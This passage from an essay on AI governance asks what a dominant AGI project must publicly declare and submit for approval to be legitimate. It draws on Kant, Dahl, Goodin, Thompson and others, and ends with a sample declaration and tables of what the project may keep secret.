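The result also depends on how precisely someone describes the plan. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. Publishing the date would ruin the operation, but this does not make it unjust, and the police can safely publish a general policy of surprise raids. A project could abuse this flexibility by describing its plan so vaguely that nobody would resist. "We will do whatever protects humanity" passes easily, even if the managers think that protecting humanity requires overthrowing several governments. The project should at least have to publish what kinds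 of action it might take and against whom.

Kant added the positive principle that a maxim agrees with justice if it needs publicity to succeed. A sincere promise of restraint seems to fit, because it can reassure rivals only if they hear it. A false promise must also be heard, but the full plan behind it, to reassure rivals until they are helpless and then attack, works only in secret.

### Secret policies under public rules

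Some reasonable policies would fail if everyone knew about them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, whom Chinen quotes, noted that citizens cannot evaluate such policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Thompson proposed making the rules about secrecy public. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy*, reports that he accepted secrets when they were necessary, or when there was "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Citizens might not know what the government was hiding, but they would know what kinds of things it was allowed to hide and could argue about whether it should be.

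Governments have often failed to meet this standard. Thompson (2004), in *Democratic Secrecy*, an essay first published in 1999, observed that the American government created more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and that until recently even its criteria for classifying information had been secret. The 1948 decision not to settle when the United States would use the atomic bomb also failed to meet it, because NSC 30, the paper recommending silence, was itself secret.

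Mokrosinska argues that people authorise decisions all the time without knowing what they are. Most citizens have never read most of the laws they live under. They accept a law because of who made it and how, provided the lawmakers stayed within limits that citizens had set. They can accept a secret decision on the same terms.

This argument covers only what philosophers call shallow secrets, where people know that the government is hiding something but not what it is. It does not cover deep secrets, whose existence people do not suspect, because a government cannot expect people to respect a restriction it has never told them about. The public could therefore permit a project to keep the details of its cyberweapons secret, but the project could not claim permission for a weapons programme that the public did not suspect.

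### Dahl on rule by experts

The people who run a dominant project may believe they understand AI too well to need anyone's permission. The political scientist Robert Dahl called the general form of this belief guardianship, the idea that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule for everyone's good. Plato, Confucius and Lenin all defended versions of it. Dahl (1985) tested guardianship on nuclear policy in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He thought nuclear policy gave guardianship as much support as any subject could, because few policies are so complex and none could affect more people.

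Dahl listed five questions that nuclear policymakers must answer: whether nuclear war is ever justified, whether a country may risk one in order to deter one, when it should use the weapons, what it may target, and when it should surrender instead. Experts can supply facts relevant to each question. In war games that the German defence ministry held in 1962, for example, nuclear attacks on only military targets would have killed 10 to 15 million people. But someone still has to decide whether any military aim is worth so many deaths. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small group in charge of nuclear weapons was especially qualified to make moral judgements, and suspected that its training might even dull its moral sense.

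An engineer may know better than anyone how likely an AGI is to escape human control, but knows no more than a nurse or a bus driver about how much of that risk is worth taking to stop a dictator from building AGI first.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes guardianship inside a company. Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI while it was drafting a framework for dangerous systems. The highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger all of humanity, but the first draft did not rule out releasing them. When staff objected, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine ever wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive was still the main judge of whether it had, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

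Dahl's argument does not show that the public would decide well. It removes one common reason for letting a project decide alone.

### Goodin on who should have a say

If the experts should not decide alone, someone has to determine who else takes part. A vote cannot settle this, because people would first have to agree on who could vote. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) examines the popular answer that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

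The obvious version of this principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision actually affects, is circular because who is affected depends on the result of the vote. Suppose a dominant country votes on whether to seize another country's lithium mines. If the proposal passes, the miners lose their jobs, so they should have had a vote. If it fails, nothing happens to them, so perhaps they should not have. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and that this means almost everyone in the world.

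A dominant AGI project might disarm any government on Earth, or train a system that escapes control and kills everyone. Every person alive has an obvious interest in those decisions. Critics object that a principle must be wrong if it gives eight billion people a vote on everything, but that objection, though persuasive for a town's parking rules, is much less persuasive here.

A worldwide vote would still be a bad way to make these decisions. Authoritarian governments would control how their citizens voted, and the election might take years to organise, while the project's lead might last only months. Goodin discussed two alternatives that keep the electorate small. The electorate can accept limits on what it does to outsiders, or it can compensate the outsiders it harms. A promise not to disarm other states is one such limit. Compensation can work for lost jobs or exports, but it can't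 make up for losing a country or reach people an AI has killed, so the project would have to accept limits for the worst harms.

### Buchanan and Keohane on global institutions

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) looked for a standard that does not need a world electorate in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They were thinking of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They did not consider the consent of states sufficient, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also thought that a worldwide democracy was not feasible. In their view, a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic governments and meet three further conditions:

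- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that the feasible alternatives would not.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.

Outsiders also need reliable information, so that they can judge whether the institution meets these conditions and challenge its goals.

This standard is more practical than Goodin's, and a published declaration would help people apply it, because they could compare the project's conduct with what it declared. But a dominant project could easily exploit the condition about feasible alternatives. Once it has shut down its competitors, it can truthfully claim that nobody else offers anything better. A fair comparison would include what other people could have built if the project had left them alone.

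Buchanan and Keohane also wrote about institutions that depend on their members, such as the World Trade Organization, which states can leave or stop funding. Nobody could leave the territory of a project that dominated the world, so it should have to meet a higher standard than the one Buchanan and Keohane set.

### A company, a government and an alliance

A company can claim the consent of its shareholders, employees and customers, but each group has agreed to something narrow. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has accepted a price and terms of use, but hasn't agreed to let the company decide whether a foreign army keeps its missiles. This would be true even if the company had a billion customers. A company can get public authority only from a government, through a law that defines what the company may do.

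An elected government has a much better claim over its own citizens, who chose it and can vote it out. Mokrosinska argues that citizens can owe it obedience even when they think a particular decision is mistaken. But people who chose a government for its policies on taxes and hospitals did not thereby approve its use of a decisive advantage. The government would have a stronger mandate if it published its plan for using that advantage before an election and put the plan to a vote in the legislature. Sagar (2007) points out in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections can control a government only if voters and rival candidates have the information to judge its performance.

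The same government has little claim over anyone else. Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2024 with about 77 million votes, from slightly less than 1% of the world's population.

An alliance can combine several electorates. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 1.1 billion people between them. This gives some support to Belfield's view that an allied project could be more legitimate than a national one. But roughly seven out of eight people in the world would remain outside such an alliance. Members that rely on the leading country for chips or military protection might also be afraid to refuse consent. And when a decision goes wrong, voters may struggle to tell which government to blame.

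Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining AI projects. By then the adversaries might have nothing left to bargain with. For their consent to be meaningful, the partnership would have to start negotiating with them much earlier.

### What a project owes to foreigners

John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that voters have a duty to people who cannot vote. According to the Encyclopedia, this was one of his reasons for opposing the secret ballot. British women could not then vote in parliamentary elections, and Mill thought they were entitled to see how men used their votes. Citizens of a country with a dominant project would similarly be choosing for foreigners, who would have no vote but would have to live with the result.

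At a minimum, then, the project owes foreigners a public explanation that they can criticise. An explanation alone would not be enough, because the project could ignore their criticism, just as men could ignore women who were able to watch them vote but had no vote themselves.

What else the project owes people in other countries should depend on what it could do to them. If it could overpower their country, it owes them limits that someone outside the project can enforce. If it plans something whose dangers it cannot confine to its own country, such as training a system that might escape control, it owes them a share in the decision. Saunders similarly thinks that those deciding about a risk to the whole world should ideally involve people outside the United States and try to find out what the public thinks, instead of relying on governments to represent it. A council with members from many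 countries could do some of this if it had the power to delay a training run.

### The minimum contents of a declaration

A declaration has to be specific enough that people know what they are accepting or refusing. These arguments suggest that it must cover at least six matters:

1. **Who decides, and how others can remove them.** People who cannot dismiss a decision-maker have given their power away instead of lending it. The declaration should name particular offices, because "the company" cannot lose its job.
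2. **Which uses it forbids.** Citizens can authorise decisions they have not seen only if those decisions stay within known limits. These should cover the treatment of other states as well as the project's power at home.
3. **Who gains.** People need to know what the decision-makers stand to win before they can judge their advice. Saunders would not leave a risky decision only to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake, and also doubts that people who have spent years building a system can think critically about its dangers.
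4. **How long any exceptional power lasts.** Officials can nearly always find a reason to treat the present case as an exception, so the end date should not depend on their judgement. When the British government used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, the Information Commissioner warned that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.
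5. **How the project can change the declaration.** People who agreed to one text have not agreed to whatever replaces it. Kant considered a ruler who makes a promise as head of state and then escapes it by claiming to be a mere official with a duty to save the country. He thought nobody would make an alliance with a ruler who admitted to this.
6. **Who can check and enforce it.** If only the project can do so, the other five items depend entirely on its word. The declaration should name the inspectors, the court and any device that would bind the project after it became dominant.

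A project that published all six would still need approval from the people concerned. A company would need a law or a licence. A government would need a vote in its legislature and preferably an election, and an alliance would need a treaty that each member's parliament had ratified.

### What may stay secret

Thompson's rule allows a project to hide a lot of information, as long as people know what kinds it hides and who can see them.

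| What the project may hide | What the public must know |
|---|---|
| The software flaws its systems can exploit | Who may order a cyberattack, and for what purposes |
| Its code and model weights | Who has access to them |
| Its latest test results | Which abilities it tests for, and which outsiders see the results |
| The time of a defensive operation | The conditions under which it may use force |
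| How it learns about rival projects | Who outside the project checks its claims about them |

Secrecy about intelligence methods can even help people make informed decisions. Chinen gives the example of the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If they had published what they learnt, Japan would have changed its codes and the information would have stopped. But a project could misuse this argument to hide almost anything. Saunders thinks the danger of leaks to enemies should not automatically justify secrecy, and that anyone who cites it should identify a specific threat based on current intelligence.

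Somebody outside the project has to see its secrets soon enough to act on them. Mokrosinska describes two common methods. Governments can publish old documents, as the Netherlands does by reviewing secret files for release after 25, 50 or 75 years. This would be too slow for a technology whose outcome might be decided in a few months. Alternatively, a small committee of legislators or judges can see the material immediately, but its members may go easy on their own party, and they depend on officials to hand over the evidence. Germany reduces the first problem by having majority and opposition parties take turns chairing its committee. A committee overseeing an AGI project would also need its own inspectors, so that it did not have to rely on the project's managers for information.

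Some people would allow deeper secrecy in an emergency. Congress knew little about the Manhattan Project, and Gabriel Schoenfeld has defended this, arguing that self-preservation is a democratic government's most basic task. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska replies that necessity cannot give a government authority. She argues that if a serious enough threat suspends the rules, each new threat becomes a reason to suspend them more easily, until no rule remains. She accepts that people may later be glad that officials broke the rules, but says this approval would vindicate the officials without showing that they had been entitled to act.

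Officials who expect this later judgement at least have a reason to be careful. A project that gained a decisive advantage in secret might never face that judgement, because the people with the most reason to condemn the project might no longer be able to.

### A sample declaration

A company could cover all six items in three sentences:

> A board of nine people must approve every military or police use of our systems. The legislature appoints them and can dismiss them. The board may never approve an attack on another state, surveillance of political opponents or help for anyone trying to hold office illegally. We will pay 10% of our profits to a trust for everyone alive. After 60 days of exclusive use, we will give the legislature and outside auditors equal access to any new system. The auditors may inspect our systems at any time and ask a court to stop a breach of these terms. We may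 change the terms only if the legislature and the trust both agree.

The wording leaves a gap under every item:

| Item | What the sample omits |
|---|---|
| Who decides | Who controls civilian uses, including research on more capable AI |
| Forbidden uses | Election interference abroad, economic coercion, and whether defending an ally counts as an attack |
| Who gains | Who owns the other 90%, and how anyone measures the profits |
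| How long exceptional power lasts | Whether the company can start a new 60 days by building a new system |
| How the terms can change | Who runs the trust, and whether foreigners have a voice in it |
| Who checks and enforces | Who appoints the auditors, and what happens if the government ignores the court |

The most serious omission concerns foreigners. They would receive money from the trust, but every board member would answer to one country's legislature. If that legislature wanted to dominate another country, it could replace the board and change the law that made the declaration enforceable. The company also cannot give the legislature these duties just by publishing them, since legislators would have to pass a law accepting them.

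The declaration therefore needs more than three sentences, but it could open with three, because voters are much more likely to read those than a hundred pages of definitions.

### Whether the public can judge such plans

Many officials would say that ordinary people know too little about AI to judge a plan for using it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes a writer who suspects that leaders discourage public participation in nuclear policy for a similar reason.

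Dahl's distinction between facts and moral judgements answers part of the objection. Suppose a project is choosing between two plans, and its experts estimate the risks of each:

| | Chance of nuclear war | Chance that a dictatorship dominates the world |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2% | 10% |
| Plan B | 5% | 3% |

Compared with Plan A, Plan B adds three percentage points to the risk of nuclear war and removes seven from the risk of worldwide dictatorship. If these are the only dangers that matter, the choice depends on how bad nuclear war would be relative to dictatorship, which training in computer science does not help anyone judge. Plan A is better for anyone who thinks war would be more than about 2.3 times as bad (7 divided by 3), and Plan B is better for anyone who thinks the ratio is lower.

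The objection is stronger for the four percentages. Most voters cannot check them, and a project that prefers Plan B could skew its estimates. The public would need advice from experts who do not work for the project. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen at random, who would study one issue for about a year and then announce their conclusions. A group like this could question the experts on both sides, and some of its members could receive clearance to see secret evidence.

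A year is too long in a crisis, so people should debate the rules beforehand. Saunders suggests asking for views on hypothetical situations before they become possible, which also avoids revealing what a project can currently do. NSC 30 favored leaving that debate for an emergency.

The public might also judge badly. A frightened majority could vote to destroy a rival country. Under Buchanan and Keohane's condition about basic human rights, such a plan would be illegitimate however many people supported it.

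### Whether a declaration takes away later generations' choices

A declaration that lasts for decades will bind people who were children or not yet born when the project published it. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem about constitutions in 1789. He calculated that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

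Publishing nothing would not protect later generations either, because whoever controls the project would still make the important decisions, and some of them would be permanent. If those decisions led to a worldwide dictatorship, people who grew up under it would have far less choice than people who inherited an inconvenient promise.

Jefferson's rule would be dangerous if it applied to the whole declaration, because the ban on a dominant country conquering its neighbours would lapse every 19 years. The rule works much better for permissions. A board's power to approve military uses, or a company's exclusive access to a new system, should end on a fixed date unless people renew it. The bans on conquest and on rigging elections should stay in force until somebody changes them, since they mostly protect other people's ability to choose.

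Other promises fall between these two. A rule that gives 10% of profits to a trust might suit the world of 2030 but make little sense in 2080, when the economy could be unrecognisable. The project could require a review of such terms every ten years and keep the old terms in force until a new agreement replaced them, so that it couldn't end its obligations by refusing to agree to anything.

Even a ban on attacking other states could turn out to be a mistake, for example if it kept a later generation from stopping a genocide. That generation should be able to change the ban, but only if a large majority of the countries it protects agree. Requiring all of them to agree would be even slower, and could let a country committing the genocide block the change.
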